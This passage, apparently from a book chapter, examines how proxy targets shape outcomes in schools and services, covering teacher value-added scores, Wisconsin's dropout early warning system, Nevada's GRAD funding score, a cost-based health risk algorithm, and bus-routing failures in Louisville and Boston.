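Teachers who cheated did so most often for pupils between the 25th and 50th national percentiles. Jacob and Levitt note that this fits the probation rule, which counted only pupils at or above the national average. Honest teachers face the same incentive. In a hypothetical class of 30, the pass mark is 60 and extra tutoring adds five marks to any pupil's score. Tutoring a pupil on 58 raises the pass rate by more than three percentage points, but tutoring one on 35 or 85 doesn't change it.

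Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach tested for this in *Left Behind by Design* (2010). In 2002 a new federal law, No Child Left Behind, attached high stakes to a state test that had mattered little to Chicago schools. They compared fifth-graders who took the test that year with fifth-graders who had taken it in 2001 and had similar scores in third grade. Pupils in the middle of the range did better under the new law in both reading and maths. The weakest pupils did not, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. Neal and Schanzenbach found much the same pattern among sixth-graders after Chicago's own reform in 1996.

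The study measured these gains on the high-stakes test itself, so part of them may be score inflation. It also assumes that the two year groups were otherwise alike. But in an unusually able year group, the lowest scorers would probably have done better too, so the concentration of gains among middle scorers is good evidence that teachers shifted their attention.

An obvious remedy is to give schools credit for every pupil's progress, wherever the pupil starts.

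### How value-added scores work

Value-added models do this for individual teachers. The software uses past records to work out what pupils with a given history usually score:

predicted score = a + b × last year's score + adjustments for other characteristics

A value-added model predicts each pupil's score from the previous year's score, subtracts the prediction from the actual score, and averages the differences over the class. If pupils who scored 480 last year typically score 500 this year, a pupil who goes from 480 to 520 contributes a difference of 20 points to the average.

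Some of the class average is luck, so many models shrink it towards zero. Suppose the true effects of the invented district's teachers have a standard deviation of 12 points, and pupils' unexplained differences have a standard deviation of 60. In a class of 25, luck then gives the class average a standard deviation of 60/√25, or 12 points. Half of the variance between classes is luck, so a teacher whose class beat its predictions by an average of 20 points gets an estimate of 10. If the same teacher's second class of 25 did equally well, the estimate would rise to about 13.

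The subtraction measures the teacher's effect only if the class doesn't differ in any other way from the pupils used for the prediction. If a principal gives one teacher the pupils whose parents pay for tutors, and the model has no data on tutoring, the teacher is credited with the tutors' work. If someone inflated a class's scores last spring by altering answers, the next teacher is measured against predictions that honest teaching can't meet.

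### Houston's secret scores

Houston's school district bought value-added scores from EVAAS, a product of the software company SAS, and used them in decisions about teachers' bonuses and dismissals. SAS treated the code as a trade secret, so teachers could not recalculate their scores, and their union sued.

In May 2017 a federal judge ruled in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. The district had told them that correcting one teacher's data would mean rerunning the analysis for everyone, which could change other teachers' scores. The judge allowed a trial on the claim that this denied teachers a fair procedure.

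The judge rejected the plaintiffs' argument that the scores were too unreliable for any rational employer to use, which is very hard to prove under American law. The ruling therefore didn't establish how well EVAAS measured teaching. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores the teachers couldn't verify.

### From test scores to earnings

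The best evidence that value-added measures something important comes from *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers* (2014), a pair of papers by Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff that linked the school records of more than a million children in a large city to tax records. Having a teacher one standard deviation better on value-added for a single year raised a pupil's earnings at age 28 by about 1.3 percent and the chance of attending college at 20 by 0.8 percentage points, from an average of 37 percent. Replacing a teacher in the bottom 5 percent with an average one would add roughly $250,000 to a class's combined lifetime earnings, discounted to the time of teaching, or about $9,000 per pupil in a class of 28.

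Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff had to show that good teachers weren't just getting pupils who would have done well anyway. They first used the tax records to check whether adding family income and similar facts, which the model didn't include, would change the predictions much. They then looked at staff changes. If a teacher with value-added of 0.3 standard deviations leaves one of a school's three fourth-grade classes and an average teacher takes over, the grade's average should fall by 0.1 standard deviations. Scores changed almost exactly as predicted.

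Jesse Rothstein (2017) repeated the analysis with data from North Carolina and got very similar results, but objected to the method. He found that when better teachers arrived, the incoming pupils also tended to have higher scores from the year before those teachers taught them. After adjusting for this, he estimated a moderate bias, with a variance 10 to 35 percent as large as that of teachers' true effects. He also found that the long-term results depended heavily on which characteristics the model included.

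Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff replied that prior scores are a misleading check, because some of the same scores are used to estimate value-added. For example, a good year for a whole school would raise both the pupils' earlier scores and its teachers' estimates, creating a correlation even if no one had sorted the pupils. After this exchange, the claim about test scores remained fairly well supported, since even by Rothstein's higher estimate, most of the variation reflects real differences between teachers. The claim about earnings is less secure. It depends more on statistical adjustment, because there were too few older pupils to test it precisely using staff changes.

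The larger problem with using value-added as a target is that most of the records came from years when the district didn't judge teachers by it. They show that value-added worked as a proxy when nobody was trying to raise it.

*School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016), by David Deming, Sarah Cohodes, Jennifer Jennings and Christopher Jencks, comes closer to testing what happens when schools are under pressure to raise a proxy. It compares pupils from Texas high schools that faced different pressures over their ratings in the 1990s. Scores rose at schools that risked the lowest rating, and years later their pupils were more likely to have finished a four-year degree and earned more at 25. Pupils at schools close to earning a higher rating saw no overall benefit, and the low-scoring pupils among them later did considerably worse. These schools appear to have placed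 more of their low-scoring pupils in special education, which kept those pupils' scores out of the rating.

Klein and colleagues found that this same state testing programme exaggerated progress. Inflated scores can therefore come with real benefits, and one rating system can help or harm pupils, depending on the easiest way for a school to improve its rating.

### What test scores miss

Even an uninflated test score leaves out much of what teachers do. In *What Do Test Scores Miss?* (2018), Kirabo Jackson calculated a second kind of value-added for ninth-grade teachers in North Carolina, using pupils' absences, suspensions, course grades and on-time promotion to tenth grade. Teachers who raised test scores were only slightly more likely than others to improve this behaviour measure.

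The behaviour measure predicted graduation better than test scores did. A teacher one standard deviation above average at improving behaviour raised pupils' chance of graduating by about 1.5 percentage points, compared with about 0.1 for a teacher equally far above average at raising test scores. With both measures, Jackson could predict more than twice as much of the variation in teachers' long-term effects than with test scores alone. A school that rewarded only test scores would overlook many of the teachers who do most to keep pupils in school.

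*How to Measure a Teacher* (2023), by Ben Backes, James Cowan, Dan Goldhaber and Roddy Theobald, compared measures based on test scores with measures based on behaviour. Behaviour better predicted whether pupils finished high school and whether they went to college at all, but test scores better predicted whether they attended a selective college. A district's choice of measure therefore affects which pupils' futures it gives the most weight.

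In *Moving Beyond the Failure of Test-Based Accountability* (American Educator, 2017), Koretz cites an earlier version of Jackson's work but thinks it isn't yet clear how to add behaviour to teachers' targets. Teachers assign course grades themselves and can decide not to report misconduct, so they could improve these numbers even more easily than test scores. Jackson's results, like those on earnings, come from measures that teachers had little reason to manipulate.

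### What carries over to software

Teachers narrowed their lessons because their jobs or their schools' ratings were at stake. Software can crowd out untested work without any motive, as in the timetable example. A program that assigns tutors to maximise the pass rate will send them to pupils just below the pass mark, probably more consistently than any teacher would. However, a program can alter answers only if it can change the record used to score it.

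A program also lacks the conscience that limits a teacher's response to pressure, and it applies the same rule in every school that uses it. Koretz points out that score inflation among human teachers varies from school to school, so a district may reward the wrong schools. If every school used the same program, the inflation might be more even and the ranking of schools fairer, but nobody could compare them with unaffected schools nearby and see that all the scores were too high.

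People can still influence the measured results when schools use software. A principal can change how clerks record absences, and a vendor can choose which test to report in its brochure. Investigators can run a program again on altered records, which they can't do with a teacher. Houston's teachers couldn't do this because the code was secret. As Klein and colleagues recommended for states, a district can still check the gains from time to time with an outside test, preferably one the vendor hasn't used to tune its product.

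## Audits of scores that decide who gets help

Outsiders have had better access to some of the scores used to decide who gets extra help than Houston's teachers had to the score used to evaluate them. Wisconsin gave a university team nearly a decade of data on its dropout score. Consultants studied the score Nevada uses to distribute school funding, and researchers used a hospital's records to test a score for choosing which patients get extra help. The audits addressed different questions, and each could miss a fault that another would have found.

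### Wisconsin's coloured list

In 2011, Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction asked for $20 million to send to struggling districts, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*. The governor refused and cut nearly $800 million from public schools. The department instead turned to prediction and started the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), hoping schools could step in early if they knew by sixth grade who was likely to drop out.

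DEWS gave each pupil a score from 0 to 100, meant to show their chance of graduating within four years of starting high school. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* lists the main inputs, all from the previous school year: attendance, days lost to suspension or expulsion, changes of school, and state test results in English and maths. The model also used the pupil's school and "demographic attributes", which included race and eligibility for free or reduced-price lunch.

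The software turned the score into a colour by adding and subtracting a margin of error, which was about 3 points for nearly everyone. If the score plus the margin was below 78.5, the pupil was high risk (red). If the score minus the margin was above 78.5, the pupil was low risk (green). Everyone else was moderate risk (yellow). With a 3-point margin, a pupil on 75 was red, one on 76 yellow and one on 82 green. About 11 percent of pupils were red each year and 6 percent yellow. Officials had chosen 78.5 early on to get a suitable number of pupils in each group.

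### How well the score predicted

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared eighth-grade DEWS scores with whether about 215,000 pupils later graduated on time. Nearly 97 percent of pupils labelled green did, as did 83 percent of those labelled yellow and just under 70 percent of those labelled red. The AUROC was 0.80, which means DEWS ranked pupils well by the usual standards of prediction.

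The scores themselves were too low, however. The department told schools that a score of 60 meant that 60 percent of similar pupils had graduated on time, but the true rates were consistently higher. The error also differed by race. Among pupils with an 80 percent graduation rate, white pupils had scores of around 35, while other pupils had scores closer to 60. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would have reached the white pupils before the others, although both groups were equally at risk.

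In 2023 The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, reported that almost three in four of the pupils DEWS predicted would not graduate on time did so. It also found that these false alarms were significantly more common among Black and Hispanic pupils than among white pupils.

The overall figure is weaker evidence against the score than it seems, because every pupil who scored below about 75.5 was labelled red. With that cutoff, even a perfectly calibrated score would have put many future graduates in red. Pupils labelled red were still about three times as likely as the average pupil to fail to graduate on time.

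The racial comparison is harder to square with the university team's results. At any given score, white pupils were more likely to graduate than others, so one might expect red labels to be wrong more often for white pupils. The likeliest explanation is that there are two ways to count false alarms. Take two invented groups of 1,000 pupils:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 50 | 400 |
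| Labelled high risk but graduated on time | 40 | 240 |
| Everyone who graduated on time | 940 | 780 |
| Share of labels that were wrong | 80% | 60% |
| Share of graduates who had been labelled | 4% | 31% |

The label is wrong more often in group A, but graduates from group B are about seven times as likely to have been labelled. A counsellor deciding whom to call has reason to care about how often the label is wrong, while a pupil who resents being labelled has more reason to care about how often graduates are labelled.

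### Comparing pupils on either side of the cut-off

Some pupils labelled red may have graduated because the label led to help. Red pupils graduated less often than yellow ones, but they were at higher risk to begin with, so comparing the two groups can't show whether the label helped.

Perdomo and colleagues used regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. A pupil whose score plus margin came to 78.4 was labelled red, and one at 78.6 was labelled yellow. A single absence or a slightly better test mark could have changed either pupil's label, so the two are alike in almost everything else. If schools gave red pupils more help and the help worked, the graduation rate should jump at the cut-off.

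The researchers analysed only the 1,888 pupils whose scores were within one point of the boundary between red and yellow. They fitted a straight line to the graduation rate on each side, because even within that narrow band pupils with higher scores might graduate slightly more often. The gap between the two lines at the boundary is the estimated effect of the label.

The estimated difference in graduation rate was 4.8 percentage points in favour of pupils labelled red, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) from −2 to 11.6. Moving from green to yellow raised the rate by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect.

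The Markup, which had seen the findings before publication, reported that DEWS "has had no effect" on pupils labelled high risk. The evidence is too imprecise to support that claim. The interval also includes effects larger than the seven points found in the advising trial at Georgia State University. Its width implies a standard error of about 3.5 points, which would give the study only about a 30% chance of detecting a true effect of five points.

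The estimate also covers only the difference between red and yellow labels for pupils near the boundary. The department let schools set their own thresholds, and a school that helped every red and yellow pupil equally would show no jump between the two colours, however good its help was. It is unclear how many schools acted on the labels. Perdomo and colleagues restricted their analysis to districts that logged in at least once a year, which is weak evidence of use. In an informal survey by The Markup, 38 percent of the 80 districts that responded said they used the predictions. One superintendent said, "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out.'"

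Randomised trials of other early warning systems had also found little effect, at least in the short run. Perdomo and colleagues describe one from 2014 with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils in three Midwestern states. After a year, the schools assigned to use a system had slightly less chronic absence, but no fewer suspensions or pupils with low grades. A later trial in 41 schools had similar results after two years.

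### Targeting schools instead of pupils

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin had needed a score for each pupil. They trained one model on everything in the records and another only on facts about the pupil's surroundings, such as the size of the year group, the school's average maths score and the district's median income. They tested both on about 40,000 other pupils and looked at the 11 percent that each model ranked as most at risk.

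Of the pupils chosen by the full model, 61 percent graduated on time, compared with 68 percent of those chosen by the school-level model. The researchers argue that this difference hardly matters. If help adds five percentage points to the chances of anyone who isn't already nearly certain to graduate, helping 1,000 pupils from either list produces 50 more graduates.

This conclusion depends on help working equally well for everyone on both lists. Of 1,000 pupils on the full model's list, about 390 would not graduate on time without help, compared with about 320 on the school-level list. If help got one in eight of these pupils to graduate on time, the full model's list would yield about 49 extra graduates and the school-level list 40. But pupils on the school-level list had better attendance and test scores, so they may have been closer to graduating and easier to help, like the students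 in the middle of the range who responded best to reminders in New York.

The school-level model works as well as it does because Wisconsin is so segregated. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of the state's dropouts. Picking out whole schools also makes it natural to consider remedies such as smaller classes, which a school cannot give to just one pupil. The model's main drawback is that it overlooks struggling pupils in successful districts. About 10 percent of the pupils in the test were not on its list even though the full model gave them less than a 90 percent chance of graduating. The researchers warn that the result may not hold in a place like New York City.

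### Pupils' reactions and the end of the scores

Schools sometimes used the label for purposes that had little to do with graduation. Middle schools in Racine used DEWS to choose pupils for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive children to a separate classroom. A pupil could be at risk of graduating late because of absences or low marks without ever disrupting a lesson.

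Pupils whom The Markup interviewed were surprised that the system existed, and some found the high-risk label discouraging. Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, two Black pupils at a high school near Milwaukee, later wrote that they objected mainly to the state's use of race to forecast their future. Newton, who was working three jobs while taking college-level courses, said that the pair had "proved the algorithm wrong", although two pupils' success can't disprove a probability and neither mentions having seen their own score. Townsend thought the state should use such information to improve conditions in high-risk areas, including the schools she had attended on the north side of Milwaukee, and the university team recommended something similar.

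The uncertain effect also raised a legal question. García Mathewson explains in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* that American civil rights law lets a government treat people differently by race only if doing so is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing dropout could be such an interest, but a label that doesn't prevent dropout is hard to defend on that ground. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union suggested using data about groups of pupils where that would be enough.

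The department's spokesperson denied that DEWS was racist. "It's math that reflects our systems," she said. She added that the education system was systemically racist, which was why the department needed tools like DEWS. On PBS Wisconsin, the department defended DEWS by saying it uses the past to predict the future to change course in the present.

Wisconsin no longer issues the scores. Its Department of Public Instruction withdrew them on 12 October 2023, along with a second set that predicted readiness for college and careers, and said it was evaluating the future of both systems. On its *Early Warning Systems* page, the department tells districts to keep using local data to decide whom to help. That notice was still there in August 2026. Perdomo and colleagues presented their study of the scores as a conference paper in 2025, more than a year after the department withdrew them.

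### Nevada's funding score

Nevada uses a similar prediction to decide how much money schools get. The state pays schools extra for pupils who are learning English, gifted or at risk. It used to count pupils as at risk if they qualified for free or reduced-price lunch. A 2023 law changed the definition to the fifth of pupils "most in need of additional services and assistance to graduate", as quoted in the Nevada Department of Education's *The Use of GRAD Score to Identify At-Risk Weighted Funding*.

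To find that fifth, the state uses the GRAD score, made by Infinite Campus, which supplies its districts' record-keeping software. Infinite Campus trained the model on earlier pupils' records to predict on-time graduation. The model's inputs include grades, lateness, absences, changes of address and immigrant status, according to the Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm*. The score runs from 50 to 150, and The Nevada Independent's *Nevada's new education funding formula 'a huge stride' but funding needs persist* gives the funding cut-off as 72.

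According to counts from the Nevada Department of Education, the score put 97,395 pupils in the at-risk group for 2023–24. But the state pays for each pupil only under the highest category they qualify for, so pupils who were also learning English or in special education didn't count towards at-risk funding.

| | 2022–23 (lunch eligibility) | 2023–24 (score) | 2024–25 (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils funded as at risk | 271,618 | 63,049 | 60,727 |
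| Total at-risk funding | $66.9 million | $197.8 million | $200.1 million |
| Average per funded pupil | $246 | $3,138 | $3,294 |

Most districts received more at-risk money in 2023–24 because the total had tripled, but three districts (Elko, Churchill and Humboldt) received less. A number of charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, also received less. At one of them, Mater Academy of Nevada, the number of funded pupils fell from 1,951 to 45, and at-risk money fell from $470,351 to $141,213.

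The growth in the total obscures part of the new definition's effect. If the state had divided the same $197.8 million equally among the 271,618 pupils on the old count, each would have brought in about $728. Mater Academy would have received about $1.4 million, ten times what it got, and schools under the state's charter authority about $15.5 million instead of $9.6 million. The district that includes Las Vegas would have received about $156 million instead of $165 million.

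### Likely to drop out, or in need

*Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025) examined the score for the state and defends it as a more precise way to direct money than a broad category such as poverty. By 2023–24, 82 percent of Nevada's pupils were eligible for free or reduced-price lunch, so the old measure barely distinguished one pupil from another. An extra $246 per pupil buys very little, while $3,294 could pay for regular tutoring.

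But a pupil can need help and still be likely to graduate. A child who reads badly but attends every day and moves up with her class may well get a diploma. Such pupils appear to be common in Tanner and colleagues' data. On the state English test, 26 percent of pupils outside the at-risk group scored at the lowest level, compared with 60 percent of those in it. Because far more pupils were outside the group than in it, those outside made up roughly six in ten of the lowest scorers. Only about 35 percent of pupils whose families received public assistance were in the at-risk group.

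Whether these omissions are mistakes depends on the purpose of the money. If the purpose is only to produce diplomas, the score can reasonably leave out a weak reader who will graduate anyway. If it is to help children learn or to offset poverty, graduation is the wrong outcome to predict. Even if diplomas are the only goal, a forecast based on past pupils reflects the help those pupils received, whereas the legal criterion is whether a pupil needs help to graduate.

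Tanner and colleagues found that pupils in foster care, special education or English classes were more likely than others to be in the at-risk group, and took this as some evidence of face validity. The evidence is weak, partly because grades and attendance go into the score, so pupils with low scores are likely to be doing badly at school anyway. The study assumes that the score predicts graduation accurately and doesn't test it against who graduated.

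It found that the at-risk group changed substantially from year to year. Between 2022–23 and 2023–24, 27 percent of the funded pupils lost their status because their scores changed, and other pupils, equal in number to 30 percent of the original group, gained it for the same reason. If the state had used receipt of public assistance instead, the figures would have been 12 and 9 percent. The statewide total hardly changed, but Washoe County, which includes Reno, lost 36 percent of its funded pupils. A school that hires a tutor for these pupils may not have the money to keep the tutor the following year.

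Some of this instability comes from pupils improving. Educate Nevada Now's *HOPE FOR SYSTEMIC SUPPORT FOR AT-RISK STUDENTS REDUCED TO TRIAGE*, by a group that campaigns for school funding, objects that pupils lose their eligibility once the extra help starts to work. The state would also still count a fifth of pupils as at risk if every pupil in Nevada became equally more likely to graduate. A school could gain funding if its pupils improved more slowly than the rest, or lose it if they improved faster.

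This gives schools a financial reason to prefer low scores, and schools supply the data behind them. Infinite Campus doesn't reveal how much each factor counts, which may limit deliberate gaming. But this secrecy also affects honest schools. Some principals told researchers they didn't know what the factors were, so they might not be entering the data that would qualify their pupils. The Nevada Commission on School Funding had earlier been warned in a presentation that the company's method "lacks transparency". A school-finance researcher told Education Week (2024) that the public needs to understand a funding formula to support it.

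Tanner and colleagues studied the support that Nevada gives to schools with its lowest rating, which enrol 39 percent of the at-risk group. That support generally raised English and maths scores, especially around Las Vegas, but it did somewhat less for at-risk pupils, who have the highest predicted risk, than for others in the same schools. The researchers did not measure whether the at-risk money helps.

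### What Nevada has done since

The state has debated the score for more than two years without replacing it. In March 2024 the Commission on School Funding voted to remove the fixed fifth from the law and let the State Board of Education set the number of at-risk pupils every two years. In August 2025, members of the board's at-risk subcommittee worried about the score's stability and transparency, and looked at alternatives based on public assistance and test results (Nevada State Board of Education, *“At-Risk” Subcommittee Meeting* minutes, 2025).

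In October 2025 the chair of the Nevada State Board of Education's subcommittee suggested counting pupils who receive public assistance and are below grade level. This would replace a forecast with two facts about a pupil's present situation that parents could check. The data would have gaps, because children in kindergarten and some other grades don't take the relevant tests. The members asked for more analysis and made no decision.

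Nevada was still using the GRAD score in December 2025, according to minutes of the Nevada Commission on School Funding (2025). Most other states define at-risk pupils mainly by family poverty. The Commission's *Bill Draft Request* (2026) lists the fixed fifth as a possible topic for a bill, and the Commission had a draft request before it in June 2026. The legislature's next regular session is in 2027.

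### A health score that predicted cost

Neither state's audit compared pupils with the same score on an outcome that the score wasn't built to predict. The best-known audit to do so comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer extra help from nurses and easier access to appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score at a large teaching hospital. The score predicted the cost of each patient's care in the coming year and did not use race as an input. Patients in the top 3 percent automatically became candidates for the programme.

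Cost is a natural proxy for illness because sick people use more care and insurers already record what that care costs. The researchers had the scores, bills and medical records of 43,539 white patients and 6,079 Black patients. They grouped patients by score and made two comparisons within each group.

The model was built to predict costs, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. An auditor who checked only costs would have found little wrong. However, among patients at the cut-off for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also tended to have higher blood pressure and less well-controlled diabetes than white patients with the same score.

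The two results are consistent because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Likely reasons include poorer access to care and less trust between patients and doctors. A model that predicts cost accurately will reproduce that difference even if it has no information about race.

To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers ran a simulation in which they replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

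### Changing the label

Because the fault was in the label, the researchers could try a different one. They trained new models on the same hospital's data, without adding any information about patients. One model predicted total cost and another predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. Among the 3 percent of patients with the highest predictions, 14.1 percent were Black under the cost model and 26.7 percent under the illness model.

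The researchers also contacted the company that made the original score, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients would have had. The company and the researchers then built a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

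That was a large improvement from a fairly simple change, but it depended on the hospital already recording diagnoses, which were a better label. A school can't retrain its dropout model on "doing well in life" without following former pupils for years. The hospital's new label was also imperfect, since doctors can record illnesses only in patients who come to be examined.

Changing the label also doesn't show whether the programme works. The researchers noted that finding out who benefits is a separate and harder problem.

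### What each kind of audit can find

The designs differ in the faults they can detect and in the records they need.

| Design | Can it show a wrong target? | Can it show a lack of effect? | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare scores with the outcome they predict (Wisconsin) | No | No | Scores and later graduation records |
| Compare people on either side of a cut-off (Wisconsin) | No | Yes, near the cut-off, with enough people | The same records, plus the exact cut-off |
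| Compare the flagged group with other measures of need (Nevada) | It can raise doubts | No | Pupils' records and who was flagged |
| Compare people with equal scores on a different outcome (health) | Yes | No | Scores linked to records of that outcome |
| Train a new model on another label (health) | It shows who would be chosen instead | No | The training data |

Journalists can find faults that all of these designs would miss. In *DEWS and CCREWS district data*, Todd Feathers used Wisconsin's open-records law to request counts of risk labels by race in every district. Interviews revealed the use of DEWS in Racine, which no analysis of graduation records would have shown.

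Most of these checks don't require a vendor's code. Nevada's dispute has centred on the secret weights inside the GRAD score, but the state could use scores and diploma records it already holds to test whether low scores predict late graduation. Testing whether the money helps would be harder. Wisconsin's method compares pupils on either side of a cut-off, but in Nevada the money goes to schools and districts, which needn't spend it on the pupils who brought it in. Two classmates on either side of the cut-off, with scores of 72 and 73, may therefore share a tutor. The state would have to compare schools that gained different amounts for reasons unrelated to how their pupils were doing, or vary the funding at random.

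A state could also copy the health audit's main comparison. Using school records linked to tax records, as Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff did, researchers could compare earnings at 28 among former pupils who had the same dropout score, by race, school or family income. If one group earned much less than another with the same score, the diploma would be a poor proxy for that group's prospects, even if the score accurately predicted who would graduate.

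## Case reports: bus routes planned for cost, exam grades set for consistency

Nevada's funding score is secret, but a public target can also do harm. Officials in Louisville, Kentucky, and in England announced what they wanted their software to achieve, and largely got it. Within a week of launch, Louisville had closed its schools and England had abandoned the exam grades its software set.

Competent execution would prevent the harm caused by a botched launch, but even perfect execution wouldn't prevent the harm caused by a bad target. A district that confuses the two may give up a useful tool after a botched launch, or improve the software and repeat the harm because the target is still bad.

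### Louisville: fewer buses

The school district that covers Louisville has about 93,000 pupils. It ended the 2022–23 school year with 731 bus routes and expected to have about 550 drivers for the next year. Pupils were already missing lessons because of the shortage. Louisville Public Media (2023) reported that a couple of busloads at one school had missed the whole first period all year.

In 2021 the district hired the routing company AlphaRoute to redesign its bus routes and school start times together. One bus can serve several schools in a morning if they start at different times. The fullest account of what followed is *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, a review the district commissioned from Prismatic Services.

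AlphaRoute asked the district to state its objective and limits on a form. The district wrote that it wanted more efficiency "in order to improve student experience", and gave later starts for older pupils, less crowded buses and shorter rides as examples. AlphaRoute's reply began with "reduce bus count" and mentioned later starts for some older pupils, but not crowding or shorter rides. This was a reasonable reading of a contract meant to solve a driver shortage, but it put a proxy, the number of buses, ahead of student experience, the outcome the district had named.

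AlphaRoute also changed several of the limits. The question marks below are the district's own and suggest that whoever filled in the form wasn't sure of the figures.

| | District's answer | AlphaRoute's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each stop | 60 seconds? | 30 seconds |
| Extra time for each pupil getting on or off | 10 seconds? | 5 seconds |
| Arrival before the morning bell | 15–20 minutes? | 5 minutes |
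| Longest ride | 60 minutes, since extended | 70 minutes, or 90 for magnet schools |
| High-school pupils per bus | 66, ideally fewer | 55 |

Magnet schools offer special programmes and draw pupils from across the district. The last change made buses less crowded but the target harder to reach. The other changes made it easier to plan with fewer buses, but harder for drivers to keep to the plan.

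Suppose a bus collects 50 pupils at 10 stops. Loading takes 1,100 seconds, or about 18 minutes, by the district's figures and about 9 minutes by AlphaRoute's. If the district's guesses were right and the schedule had no spare time, the bus would be 9 minutes behind after one run and more than 27 minutes behind after three. A bus due at its third school five minutes before the bell would arrive about 22 minutes after it.

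The form had no question about how much longer pupils in wheelchairs take to board, and AlphaRoute's progress reports didn't show how much time buses had to load at elementary schools in the afternoon. The district had said that giving young children the same bus in both directions would make it easier to tag them for the right bus. AlphaRoute believed that matching the two journeys would require 10 percent more buses, and Prismatic estimates that 80 to 90 percent of the runs didn't match. Local staff noticed only after seeing the finished routes that some neighbouring schools now started at the same time, so their buses would delay each other in traffic.

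### The first day and after

School began on 9 August 2023. Buses arrived after the bell in 68 percent of the morning arrivals recorded by their GPS. The share rose from 45 percent at schools starting at 7:40 to 82 percent at those starting at 9:40, which is consistent with each late run delaying the next. In the afternoon, 16 percent of recorded arrivals came more than 45 minutes after dismissal. Prismatic warns that some of these records may be wrong, partly because several transfer depots are close to schools.

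Police took 59 calls about missing children after 2:20 that afternoon, though in most cases the child was soon found (Louisville Public Media, 2023). Some pupils didn't get off their buses until almost 10 p.m., according to the local television station WDRB (2023). The district cancelled the next six days of school and then brought pupils back in stages.

Many of the faults had little to do with the objective. The plan mostly left out two schools and gave no stops to about 1,500 pupils who had kept places at their old schools. Some stops required children to cross large roads without a crosswalk. The district had expected to start reviewing routes in March, but the final routes arrived in mid-July. The district's transport director had asked to join the planning months earlier and been refused. Several days before term, district leaders had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected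 buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late, but they still went ahead with the plan.

AlphaRoute blamed about 5,000 stops that the district had added to its solution. But Prismatic's estimates of the stops needed to correct faults in that solution add up to 5,018, which would account for nearly all of them. AlphaRoute disputes the review and calls Prismatic a competitor with an interest in misrepresenting its work (Louisville Public Media, 2024). Prismatic does advise districts on routes and start times. AlphaRoute also says it delivered a final product in May and the district then asked for a new solution using new data. Prismatic's lead auditor replied that the May files were incomplete and meant only for checking where the stops were (Louisville Public Media, 2024). The district's managers objected to how the auditor had presented the findings but accepted nearly all the recommendations (Louisville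 Public Media, *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit*, 2024).

The plan reached its target. In January 2024 the district ran 554 buses in the morning and 564 in the afternoon. But its buses drove 45 percent more miles in December 2023 than a year earlier, and some staff told Prismatic that drivers were routinely working up to 12 hours a day. The district was short of drivers' time, which a count of buses doesn't measure.

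In a survey that winter, 76 percent of principals said transport was worse than the year before. The district had already bought routing software from another company, six days after school started. In 2024 it decided to solve the problem by cutting buses for magnet schools, an option Prismatic had called inequitable when district staff raised it.

### Boston: routes and start times

Boston had used similar methods with more success. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won the school district's national competition for a better way to plan routes. The team's algorithm helped cut the bus fleet by 7 percent in the summer of 2017, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*. Slashdot's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses*, which quotes the news site Route Fifty, reports a saving of $5 million.

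The team then worked on start times. *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (Bertsimas et al., 2019) presents their method as a way for districts to explore trade-offs between priorities. In December 2017 Boston's School Committee unanimously approved the first reform of start times in 30 years, and the district announced new times for 105 of its 125 schools. High-school pupils would get more sleep. GBH (2017) reported that many younger children would start earlier to keep transport costs down. One school that taught children as young as three moved from 8:30 to 7:15, according to WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017).

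Parents protested that younger children would also finish earlier, leaving families to pay for more after-school care. The superintendent withdrew the timetable on 22 December, writing that it "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended" (Mission Hill Gazette, *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community*, 2018).

No bus ever ran to the new timetable, so poor execution can't explain the failure. The plan would have saved the district money partly by shifting costs to families, which the district's budget didn't include. Rerouting buses without changing school start times left less room to shift costs this way. Some of the anger may have been about the short notice, and a slower introduction might have met less resistance.

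Dimitris Bertsimas, who worked on the Boston project, founded Dynamic Ideas, according to INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*. The company trades as AlphaRoute.

### England: grades without exams

In March 2020 the government cancelled the summer's exams because of the pandemic. About 275,000 pupils were due to take A levels, which universities use to choose between applicants. Another 950,000 were due to take GCSEs, which pupils normally take at 16. The education secretary told Ofqual, England's exams regulator, to keep the distribution of grades similar to that of earlier years.

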